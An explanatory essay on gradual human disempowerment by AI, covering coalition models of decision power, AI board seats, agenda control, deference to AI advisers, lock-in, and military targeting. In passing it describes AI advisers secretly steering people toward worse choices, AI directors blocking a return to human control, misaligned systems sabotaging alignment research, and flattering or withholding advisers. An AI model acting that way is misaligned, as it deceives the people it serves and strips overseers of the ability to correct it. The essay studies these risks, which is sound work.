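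Culture matters because bargaining power is useless to people who don't think of using it. Soldiers have refused to fire on crowds partly because they shared the crowds' beliefs. If AI systems owned by the government or a few companies come to supply most of what people read and watch, those beliefs may change. Giving the state more control over these systems would protect people from the companies but, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, would also increase the state's power over what people believe.

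The same links can help people recover lost leverage. Voters who still control their government can protect unions by law, and a strong union can defend an election result by calling a general strike. Reversibility depends on whether some group that still has leverage is able and willing to restore the leverage others have lost. By this reasoning, it is most dangerous to lose human leverage early in the security forces, because whoever controls them can override a strike, a court ruling or an election. Competition between countries may make these forces among the first institutions that governments automate.

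People have more bargaining power now than they would have later in a gradual disempowerment, so they could use it now to obtain guarantees. A promise of future payments depends on someone being able to enforce it. A law that keeps enough human staff in the ports and the police for their refusal to cooperate to be disruptive would be more durable, because it would preserve part of the power needed to defend it. But it would cost money every year, and employers and ministers would always have a reason to repeal it.

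## Who can still decide: the coalition model of lost human agency

A law that keeps human staff in the ports and the police lasts only as long as its supporters can defeat a repeal. If AI systems gain seats in the bodies that vote on such laws, or choose what those bodies vote on, people could lose the ability to prevent repeal even though everyone follows the rules. Moon and Boudreaux model this kind of loss mathematically in their April 2026 RAND report. They identify the groups that can settle a decision and track how those groups change as AI systems replace people, join them, or select their options.

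### Decisive coalitions

The model comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions when their members want different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), a central question in the field is which procedures can combine individuals' rankings of policies, candidates or projects into one collective ranking.

In this theory, a coalition is any set of members, even if they have never agreed to work together. It is decisive for a choice if its members can settle that choice by voting the same way, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive as soon as any one member left.

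On a five-seat board that decides by simple majority, any three directors form a minimal coalition. Four directors are also decisive, but they would still have a majority without one of them. There are ten ways to choose three directors out of five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions. These ten are enough to describe who has power, because every larger decisive group contains at least one of them.

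### Three pathways and three metrics

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose influence over collective decisions. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in a decision because AI has automated their roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain their own decision-making power. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

To track these changes, they propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups can settle which choices), the size of the minimal coalitions, and how many of the members of those minimal coalitions are human.

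Different pathways affect different metrics, as the board shows. Suppose directors leave and nobody replaces them because software now does their work. A board of four directors has four minimal coalitions of three, a board of three has three coalitions of two, and a board of two has one coalition of two. The coalitions become fewer and smaller, but they stay entirely human. If AI systems take over the empty seats instead, the board always has ten minimal coalitions of three, and only their composition changes. Someone who tracked only the number and size of the coalitions would miss this second process.

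AI enfranchisement has already begun in a small way. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund presented an AI system called SKAI as a board member "with voting rights", according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that it can vote on strategic and financial matters. SKAI has since taken part in a board meeting chaired by the prime minister.

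### Replacing a board one seat at a time

Suppose the five-seat board chooses its own members by majority vote and replaces its directors with AI systems one by one. Suppose also that AI directors always vote against an all-human board, and that each human director independently has a 70% chance of voting for one. The last column of the table gives the chance that a majority would vote for an all-human board.

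| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI | Average human share of a coalition | Chance of a vote for an all-human board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 84% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 80% | 65% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 60% | 34% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

After the third replacement, the human directors can no longer remove the AI systems on their own, because only two humans remain and they need the vote of at least one AI director. Before then, they can vote the AI systems out if they all agree.

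Nothing about the third replacement would look unusual at the time. A director retires and an AI system takes the seat, as happened twice before. The average human share again falls by 20 percentage points. The number of all-human coalitions falls by six, then three, then one, so by that measure the third replacement is the smallest change, although it matters most. Moon and Boudreaux hope that their metrics will help detect nonlinear acceleration in the loss of agency, but neither of these numbers accelerates on this board. The chance of a vote to go back does fall faster each time, by 19 points, then 31, then 34, because fewer human directors can dissent without defeating it. With two AI seats, one human director who likes the new arrangement is enough to keep it.

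The critical seat depends on the voting rule. If a board has *n* seats, *k* of them held by AI, and a motion needs *q* votes, the number of all-human minimal coalitions is

C(n − k, q)

which is the number of ways to choose *q* people from the *n* − *k* who remain. It reaches zero once *k* is greater than *n* − *q*. If replacing a director takes four votes out of five, two AI seats are enough to stop the humans from going back, although the AI directors can't pass a motion by themselves until they have four seats. In between, neither side can change the board without the other, so the AI directors stay where they are.

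In one of RAND's recommendations, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. Requiring a human in every decisive coalition stops AI systems from acting alone, but it doesn't ensure that people can take back the power they have given to AI. On the board that needs four votes, when AI holds two seats, every decisive coalition still includes at least two people, yet people can no longer reclaim those seats. To be able to reclaim them, people need at least one decisive coalition with no AI in it.

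The AI directors might not resist, because their developers could train them to support any human majority that wanted the seats back. The third replacement would then be harmless, but the people on the board would have to rely on that training instead of their own votes.

### The terminal state

In the model's formal end point, which Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every other decisive group must contain that coalition, so each coalition member has a veto and nobody outside the coalition can affect the result. If the coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator in the technical sense. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on combining several agents' beliefs, also uses this term.

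Moon and Boudreaux propose monitoring how far a society is from the terminal state, which they treat as the point of irreversibility. That distance would be a poor guide for the board, which still has ten minimal coalitions when the third AI director arrives, as many as it had at the start. The number is still ten when AI systems hold all five seats, so people can lose all control of the board without it ever reaching the terminal state.

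The terminal state can also occur without people losing any power to AI. A board of five people who decide everything unanimously has only one minimal coalition, which is all five members. An absolute monarchy also has only one, the monarch alone. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the concentration of power in a few actors from a general loss of human influence. The number of minimal coalitions can show that power is concentrated, but only their composition shows whether people or machines hold it.

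The terminal state becomes much more relevant if the AI directors always vote alike, as copies of the same model might. Three copies would act as one director with three votes, enough to decide without anyone else. The third replacement would therefore reduce the ten minimal coalitions to one, and the board would reach the terminal state at the same time as it lost its ability to repair itself. Even two copies would reduce the ten coalitions to four, each consisting of either the three humans or both copies and one human. An organisation that fills several seats with one company's model is therefore closer to the terminal state than it appears from a list of its directors.

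### How an agenda can decide a vote

People can lose influence over a decision even if they cast every vote. Suppose three councillors have to choose a use for an empty site and rank the options like this:

| Councillor | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Library | Housing | Park |
| Beth | Housing | Park | Library |
| Carl | Park | Library | Housing |

Amir and Carl prefer the library to housing, Amir and Beth prefer housing to the park, and Beth and Carl prefer the park to the library. Whatever the council chooses, two of its three members would rather have something else. The Strategy Bridge's *Social Choice* describes the same pattern with baseball, basketball and soccer.

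An AI system prepares the agenda. The council votes on two options, and the winner then faces the third. Housing beats the park, the library beats housing, and the park beats the library, so the option that enters last always wins. If the system starts with housing against the park, for example, housing wins and then loses to the library. The system can therefore bring about any of the three results by choosing the order. The councillors vote honestly, and any two of them still form a decisive coalition in each vote. All three metrics, applied to those votes, would show a council under full human control.

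If each of the three councillors were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of three options, such a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6% of the time. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. When one option would beat every other, the order of voting makes no difference, but a system that draws up the shortlist can still defeat that option by leaving it out. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways because people wouldn't know about the options they had lost.

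A more careful count of decisive groups could detect an omitted option. If the park never reaches a vote, no group of councillors is decisive for it, however many of them want it. But whoever does the counting has to know that a park was possible, and may have got the list of options from the same system that left it out.

Agenda control should be easier to undo than the loss of seats, provided that any councillor can propose an option and has an independent way to learn about options. It would be hardest to undo if it covered decisions about the AI system itself. If a council's software also prepares the options for renewing the software contract, the council might never see a costed plan for going back to human staff.

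How much of this already happens is uncertain. US agencies use AI tools to sort the public's comments on proposed rules, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of the Trump administration's use of AI. If officials read only the sorted version, they may never see an objection that the software misfiled. Inside AI companies, agents already write much of the code, but people still seem to set the agenda. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge research ideas, cites an assessment by the evaluation group METR that found no sign that any of four leading developers let agents decide its research priorities or budget.

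People can also use the same mechanism to protect their own influence. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) models a society that agrees in advance which options are indefensible and excludes only those. The operators of an automated electricity grid, for example, decide which actions the system may take without human approval, and the system then chooses among them. This works for as long as people understand the options well enough to know which ones to exclude.

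### Approval in name only

A coalition count treats someone who approves whatever an AI system recommends as a human decision-maker. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts' decisions are their own. Fifty analysts who specialise in inferring cause and effect from data used an AI coding agent to evaluate a policy and recommend whether to expand or end it. At four points in the analysis, each analyst had to choose between two defensible methods or interpretations. A coin flip determined which one the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

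The analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 50%. A further coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favoured. This had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If that result holds up, a person who checks only the final recommendation may miss the agent's influence on the choices that led to it.

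More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Asking people whether they are still in charge is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

If five directors each followed an AI adviser 86% of the time, independently of one another, a majority would side with the adviser in 98% of votes. Real directors would argue with one another and might resist more when the stakes were high. The analysts also had little reason to resist, because both options were defensible. But people also follow bad advice. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions. Advisers secretly instructed to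 promote a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. The participants could see all four of their options, whereas an AI system that controlled the agenda could hide some of them.

The board's critical replacement could therefore come sooner than the table shows. If AI systems hold two seats and one of the three remaining humans always follows the AI systems' advice, the board has in effect lost its last all-human coalition able to decide.

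Deferring to AI is easier to reverse than losing a seat, though. A director who has approved every recommendation for ten years still has a vote and can use it differently after a scandal, if the director can still judge the alternatives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that people have meaningful agency if they can in practice shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This standard requires more than formal approval, but it doesn't require people to supervise everything. A director might meet it without ever overriding the AI, while weekly overrides on small matters might not be enough.

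### Decisions with no list of voters

Moon and Boudreaux write that their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes. The metrics fit boards, courts and parliaments best, where anyone can look up the members and the voting rule. Many of the changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues don't come from a body with known members and a voting rule. A town may lose access to credit because thousands of separate loan assessments came out negative, without anyone deciding that it should. Even a national budget is hard to describe as a vote. The cabinet and parliament approve it, but forecasters determine how much money seems to be available, and officials decide which cuts to present as feasible. One analyst might count only the members of parliament, while another might include the forecasting software and find that no all-human coalition can still decide the budget.

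The count also depends on where the analyst draws the institution's boundary. SKAI has a vote, but Fergana News asked whether its appointment was a publicity stunt, and the government that owns the fund could presumably remove it at any time. Similarly, a board on which AI systems hold all five seats has passed the point of no return under its own rules, but the company has not if human shareholders can dismiss the directors at the next annual meeting.

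If the shareholders are investment funds that let AI systems cast their votes, the shareholders' meeting may have no all-human coalition either. Parliament could still change company law, and a court could still remove the directors. People can recover the board as long as one body with authority over it still has an all-human coalition and can get its orders obeyed, which ultimately depends on the police and the army. The company could therefore pass its point of no return without any change to its own board, if the last body with authority over the board lost its all-human coalition.

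## Competition and dependence as ratchets

A company can have an all-human board and plenty of trained staff and still be unable to take work back from AI if doing so would cost too much for it to stay competitive. Suppose a haulage firm uses AI software to plan its routes and negotiate its prices. The directors regret this and vote to return the work to the old planners, who still work for the firm in other jobs and could start on Monday. But human planning would raise costs by 8%, the firm's profit margin is 4%, and its competitors are keeping their software, so the directors drop the plan.

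Four mechanisms can make it too expensive or impossible to stop relying on AI, even while people still have their skills and their votes. Rivals may keep using AI when others give it up. Each new user may make AI more valuable to the next. Engineers may rebuild other systems to depend on AI. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to do. An agreement among everyone involved would help much more with some of these mechanisms than with others.

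### Rivals who keep their AI

The extra 8% ruins the haulage firm only because its competitors don't pay it. If every haulier went back to human planners in the same month, freight prices would rise and most firms would keep most of their customers.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, but both would do better if neither did. With invented payoffs, two firms that both check their AI's work earn 3 each, and two that both accept it unchecked earn 2 each. If only one checks, it earns 1 and the other earns 4. Whatever the other firm does, a firm earns 1 more by not checking, so both stop checking and earn 2. A firm that then resumes checking alone falls to 1.

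A government can often solve this problem within its own borders by applying the same rule to every firm, but it cannot impose that rule on foreign competitors or foreign armies.

### Returns that grow with each adopter

AI may also become more useful as more people use it, because suppliers adopt the same formats, staff arrive already trained on it and developers learn from mistakes. The economist Brian Arthur showed how such increasing returns can trap a whole market. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, considers two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of adopter, R and S. They arrive in random order, and each picks whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it. The payoffs are:

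| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, and r and s measure how much each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. The other terms are what the technologies are worth with no other users. R-types naturally prefer A and S-types prefer B, but an S-type will choose A once

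n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

S-types switch to A when its lead in users outweighs their own preference. R-types switch to B in the same way if B gets far enough ahead.

Suppose the adopters are accounting firms. Technology A is AI that completes the accounts alone, and B is AI that prepares a draft for an accountant to check. R-type firms value A at 10 and B at 8, while S-type firms value A at 4 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. When A and B have equal numbers of users, B is worth 2 more on average across the two types.

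At first each type takes its favourite, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If A gets 7 ahead, S-types start choosing it too, and B gains no more users. If B gets 3 ahead, R-types switch to B, and A gains no more users. A is the worse technology, but it has a 3/(3 + 7), or 30%, chance of getting 7 ahead first and taking over the market, even though every firm chooses sensibly.

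At the moment of lock-in, a subsidy of 2 for each firm choosing B would be enough to win back the S-types. After another 100 firms have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed 101. Arthur therefore concludes that small taxes and subsidies stop working once a market has locked in.

The result depends on returns that keep growing. Arthur points out that if the benefits of experience run out, both technologies may survive. AI that works alone might then take most of the accounting market while some firms kept selling accounts checked by a person. That would leave practising accountants who could help others return to human checking.

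### When quality falls as delegation spreads

Arthur's technologies get better with use. Hila's extension to AI allows the opposite:

U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A)/C_A + r·n_A, with ∂P_A/∂n_A < 0

U_A is what a user gains from delegating, P_A is the quality of the results, C_A is the effort the user puts in, and r·n_A is Arthur's term for the benefit of doing what others do. The condition on the right means that quality falls as more people delegate, which Hila attributes to errors spreading unnoticed and people losing the ability to evaluate the results. According to the accompanying text, quality may rise at first and fall only beyond some critical level of use, so the condition should apply only past that level.

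Suppose quality starts at 90 and drops by 0.3 for each percentage point of firms that delegate, with C_A = 1 and r = 0.5. When every firm delegates, quality has fallen to 60, but each firm's payoff has risen from 90 to 110. In general, the payoff keeps rising as long as r is greater than the drop in quality per percentage point divided by C_A. Anyone who judged the technology by its popularity or its users' satisfaction would think it was getting better.

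The equation shows that lock-in can occur while quality falls, but Hila assumes that quality will fall and offers no data, simulation or theorem to support this. Developers might instead find and correct errors faster as use grows, which Arthur would expect.

The equation also doesn't produce the prisoner's dilemma. In the example, firms gain as more of them delegate, and only their clients lose. For the firms themselves to be trapped, those that still check must lose even more when the others stop checking, but the equation doesn't cover firms that check. Hila fills this gap by assuming the order of the payoffs.

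In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) reach a similar conclusion from almost the same formula. In their model, organisations send work to whichever person or system offers the best quality for its cost and fits best with what they already do. The fit improves with use, so work concentrates in one place. They too assume this feedback and don't measure it.

Hila also suggests that delegation may become unstable if undetected errors pile up, and that a lasting minority of users who insist on checking may prevent complete lock-in. Whether this minority can survive probably depends on whether customers can tell checked work from unchecked work.

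### Systems rebuilt around AI

Arthur thought the most common kind of lock-in was simpler than the model. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, then adapt their habits and equipment to it, so they are stuck with it when conditions change. Arthur quotes the economist Thorstein Veblen, who in 1915 mocked the "silly little bobtail carriages" that carried British freight. Larger wagons were available, but they didn't suit the sidings and loading equipment that railways and mines had built for small ones.

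The same could happen to an electricity grid. Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand so precisely that the operator can connect millions of home batteries and close half of its reserve power stations. Twenty years later, the old control-room staff might still remember how to balance the grid by hand, but the grid they ran had only a few hundred power stations, which they could direct by telephone. To return to manual control, the operator would have to rebuild the grid as well as retrain its staff.

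The cost of leaving a system, or switching cost, therefore includes the cost of changing everything that relies on it. Suppose bringing back human controllers would cost £10 million, but forty other companies have built services that need an answer from the grid within a second. If each company would pay £2 million to adapt, the full switching cost is £90 million, and the operator may not know about most of those companies.

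Failures of ordinary digital systems give some idea of what happens when people suddenly have to manage without them. On 14 May 2021 criminals encrypted much of the computer network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. The HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain the attack, and staff lost access to patient records, laboratory results and scans.

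Staff switched to pen and paper the same day. Emergency departments stayed open, but hospitals cancelled many outpatient appointments. Some work could not be done on paper. Radiotherapy, for example, depends on digital treatment plans, so the HSE sent urgent cancer patients to private hospitals whose computers still worked. The attackers released a decryption key after six days, but the HSE took until 21 September, over four months after the attack, to get 99% of its applications running again, according to an independent review by the accounting firm PwC.

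Manual work could resume within hours because many of the staff had used paper records before, and because doctors and nurses had been making the medical decisions while the computers stored and moved information. If an AI system had been reading the scans for twenty years, the staff could not have replaced it with pen and paper.

The HSE also only had to keep going until its computers were working again. A hospital can postpone routine appointments for a few weeks, but a country that wanted to give up a system for good would need a permanent way of doing that work. An outage is therefore better evidence about how a service copes in an emergency than about whether it could go back to working without the system.

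### Lower investment in people

Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall before AI can do the work, and a student's decision shows why it could. Suppose a profession takes eight years to learn, training costs $200,000 in fees and lost wages, and the qualification adds $20,000 a year to the student's pay. The student needs ten years of work to get the money back, so the job has to last at least 18 years from today. If the student expects AI to take it over in 15 years, training is a bad investment.

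Employers and governments reason similarly. A hospital won't build a new training ward for a specialty it expects to automate, and a university may close its course in that specialty. None of them has delegated anything to AI yet, and the existing professionals are as skilled as ever.

The forecast could also be wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals kept training them, and in 2025 the United States was short of radiologists. If hospitals had stopped, the shortage would have been much worse, and they might have had to rely on AI to read scans before it was good enough.

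The forecast would then have been partly self-fulfilling. Arthur thinks expectations about competing standards can also be self-fulfilling when returns increase strongly enough. Companies that sell AI also have an interest in persuading people that it will soon take over a profession.

### Military command

Competition is most severe in war. An army that falls behind may lose the country, a much greater loss than a haulier's customers, and no government can impose a common rule on both sides.

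The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how far delegation has gone. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps select targets. With its help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, as O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

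A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Human approval can still be meaningful at that pace, because planners can prepare the first day's targets well in advance and many officers can work at once. Giving every target two hours of one analyst's attention would require about 83 analysts on duty at all times, or 250 across three shifts, which a large army could provide.

But an army that needs to act quickly also has a reason to spend less on reviewers. Shu and Wei describe how organisations under competitive pressure try to cut the cost and delay of human review, until people are formally responsible for decisions they no longer really make. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check the intelligence behind each target.

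On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to American forces and blame it on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the military's record of the site had not kept up with changes there. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review also blamed staffing cuts, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November.

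AI's role is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Bloomberg and Petraeus could both be right, since the human decision may have been only a formality, with an officer approving a target from Maven's list without the time or information to discover that it was a school.

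After a deadly strike on a school in Iran, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures but also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The AI checks may well prevent some mistakes, since software can compare old records with new satellite images faster than people can. They also add another step that the military would have to replace if it wanted to stop relying on AI.

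Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The war with Iran gives only weak support to the idea that such speed wins wars. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces, and in July Cooper reportedly told superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The United States could perhaps have slowed down alone, taking longer over each target, without losing much militarily. But planners must also prepare for an enemy with equally fast systems, against which a delay could do much more harm. As long as they believe this, they will be reluctant to slow down, whether or not it is true.

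### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account of the meeting said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). But according to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included the military agreement Bessent described. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

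Bessent described the agreement in two ways. One version covers "any military decisions", which would include the choice of each target. The other says only that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Iran war would have met the second standard, because Trump ordered it. An officer who approves a target every minute might meet even the first.

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower and clearer agreement, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Such decisions are extremely rare, and leaders have strong reasons of their own not to leave them to software. Decisions about ordinary targets number in the thousands, and leaders don't have the same strong reasons to keep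 software from making them.

### Which ratchets an agreement could release

Rivalry is, at least in principle, the easiest of the four mechanisms to undo by agreement, because if both armies slow down together, neither falls behind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites nuclear treaties as evidence that enemies can make such bargains. Those treaties relied on physical checks. Under one, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.

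No comparable instrument can show whether an officer studied a target for an hour or approved it at a glance. Armies could show each other their procedures and staffing, and Fujimoto and Benz recommend this kind of openness as a first step. But each side would still suspect the other of using a faster process in a real war. Treaties also end, as New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, did in February 2026.

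Agreement can also free people from a technology they keep mainly because everyone else uses it. One of Arthur's examples is which side of the road people drive on. No driver can safely change sides alone, but Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967. About 83% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved it in 1963. The accounting firms in the earlier example could move from A to B together in the same way. Each S-type would gain 6 and each R-type would lose 2, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

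Sweden took four years to switch to driving on the right after deciding to do so, partly because it had to rebuild junctions and replace buses whose doors were on the wrong side. It would have needed to do this work however united the country was. Similarly, if every government in the world agreed to take AI out of its electricity grid, each would still have to rebuild the grid. The agreement would only keep them from losing business to one another in the meantime.

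An agreement could help somewhat more with falling investment in people. If a government credibly guaranteed human jobs in a profession for thirty years, students would have a reason to train for it again. But the profession would still lack the experienced staff it would have had if students had trained ten years earlier.

These differences make the timing of an agreement important. Rivalry can push organisations to delegate within months, while the rebuilding and the loss of trainees usually take years. A treaty signed early might be enough to let countries go back, because little besides the rivalry would be stopping them. If they signed it fifteen years later, they would be free to go back but might no longer have the equipment or the people to do it.

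## Whether societies would correct course in time

Gradual disempowerment would take years, during which people would live with its effects, argue about them and vote. Governments might sign a treaty early to prevent it, or voters might force them to. Some AI researchers therefore doubt that humanity would ever have to cross a point of no return.

### The case for correction

These sceptics argue that gradual disempowerment, unlike a sudden danger, would give people time to react. If an AI system or a small group plans to seize power, others may learn of the plan only when it is too late to stop it, so someone has to prepare in advance. If people were losing influence slowly, they would understand the problem much better once it had begun than anyone does today, and they could use powerful AI to help solve it. More people would also want to stop it as it got worse. The sceptics therefore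 think most work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

The argument that societies would correct course in time is strongest if disempowerment hurts people early. It might not do so if living standards keep rising, as they do in Critch and Russell's story.

Sceptics also dispute that handing decisions to AI is a loss. A defendant who hires a good lawyer has more control over the outcome of a trial than one who argues the case alone. Ministers can be selfish, closed-minded or out of their depth, so an aligned AI system (one that reliably tries to do what the people it serves want) might write a budget closer to what voters want than any minister would. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, delegating to such a system could increase people's control, and refusing could be a serious mistake.

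A client, though, can dismiss a lawyer and can usually tell when a case is going badly. People who hand the budget to an aligned system could get it back by asking, because it would act on their wishes. But they would need to know it was aligned, and it could be aligned without anyone being able to prove it. The benefits of a handover are therefore a good reason to delegate, but not to let the alternatives disappear before anyone can prove the system is aligned.

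The sceptics' third argument is that if alignment works, some people will keep power because they will still own the companies and run the governments, and AI will serve them. A president or the head of an AI company seems unlikely to lose power gradually if a truthful AI system can explain what is happening. Only a few dozen people lead the most important states and AI companies, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. Sceptics therefore think the scenario is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few people end up holding power. By one rough guess, a future in which alignment works and everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either of those.

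This may well be right, but it would reassure only those few. Everyone else could still pass a point of no return.

Finally, sceptics doubt that AI could stay moderately misaligned for long. Gradual disempowerment requires systems that neglect people's interests for years without seizing power. During those years, developers could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research, all thinking far faster than humans. If these systems were fairly well aligned, each generation would make the next better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the research, and the danger would be an AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

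Defenders of the scenario argue that developers may build AI that is very good at most tasks but poor at helping societies correct course. Training works best on tasks whose results someone can check soon afterwards. Developers have very little to train on when a harm takes thirty years to appear, as a slow decline in voters' influence might.

### Whether people with good advisers would act

In debates about the original paper, some commenters argued that trustworthy AI advisers would prevent the worst outcomes. Before letting AI run their company, shareholders would ask their own advisers whether the change would leave them powerless, and would vote against it if so. This doesn't require public spirit, since people with power usually want to keep it. If a few companies drifted out of human control anyway, everyone else could take them to court.

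One of the paper's authors answered this in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, writing that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives would not necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems. For example, the haulage directors who wanted their human planners back already understood their position, and a perfect adviser could only confirm that the firm would lose money if it acted alone. Advisers could help competitors negotiate, but even when everyone would gain from an agreement, the competitors would still have to settle how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously right. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, similarly argued in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin that people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

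Defenders also argue that most powerful AI systems will probably work for organisations, whose interests can differ from those of the people nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the King has no say in tax rates. Ministers could end up in a similar position, with AI systems governing in their name.

One commenter pointed out that the comparison with kings is flawed because English kings did not lose their power smoothly or unnoticed. Parliament's side fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later monarchs gave up much of their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to those who resisted. If political leaders lose power to AI in the same way, everyone will notice.

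Leaders could also insist that the government's AI obey them personally. That would protect them, but it would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship, because an AI system that serves the president may leave no one else in charge. A system that serves "the state" may leave no person in charge at all. Citizens would need a system that is accountable to them through courts and elections, so those institutions would still have to work.

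Advice can also fail to reach people or persuade them to act. A ministry might forbid its AI to suggest anything that could weaken the government, so the AI would refuse to tell an official how to undo the ministry's dependence on it. Companies might sell AI advisers that flatter customers, because customers like being flattered. Leaders already ignore good advice from humans. Sceptics reply that AI will have to be truthful where people can check it, and that this truthfulness may carry over to where they can't. But an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with secretly biased advisers suggested that people are not very good at checking.

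### What it costs to stay in charge

The defenders' other main reply is that if AI systems can work through in seconds what a committee discusses for a week, an organisation that waits for its committee may lose to one that doesn't. Sceptics think this overstates how much an organisation loses by keeping people in control, because people don't need to approve each move. They could tell their AI to compete as hard as it can and then decide for themselves what to do with the gains.

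In a simple example from the debate, two AI companies are racing, and the winner takes everything. One cares only about winning, while the other also wants its people to stay in control. The careful company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, so if neither company pauses, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If alignment is already solved, the careful company's AI can compete as hard as its rival's, and its chance stays close to 50%. If alignment isn't solved, suppose the company stops for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. It now wins only if it began more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. Its chance of winning with its people still in control is

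1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

This is a long delay, but the company faces it only once. If every new generation of AI needed another month of safety work, three generations would use up even the largest possible lead, and the careful company could never win. The sceptics expect something like a single delay, after which aligned systems help to align their successors. The defenders expect repeated delays, because each more capable system will need further checking.

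The example also assumes that nobody else intervenes. If a government made both companies stop for the same month, the careful one's chance of winning would return to 50%. The case for correction therefore relies heavily on governments being able and willing to intervene, which is more likely if enough people demand it.

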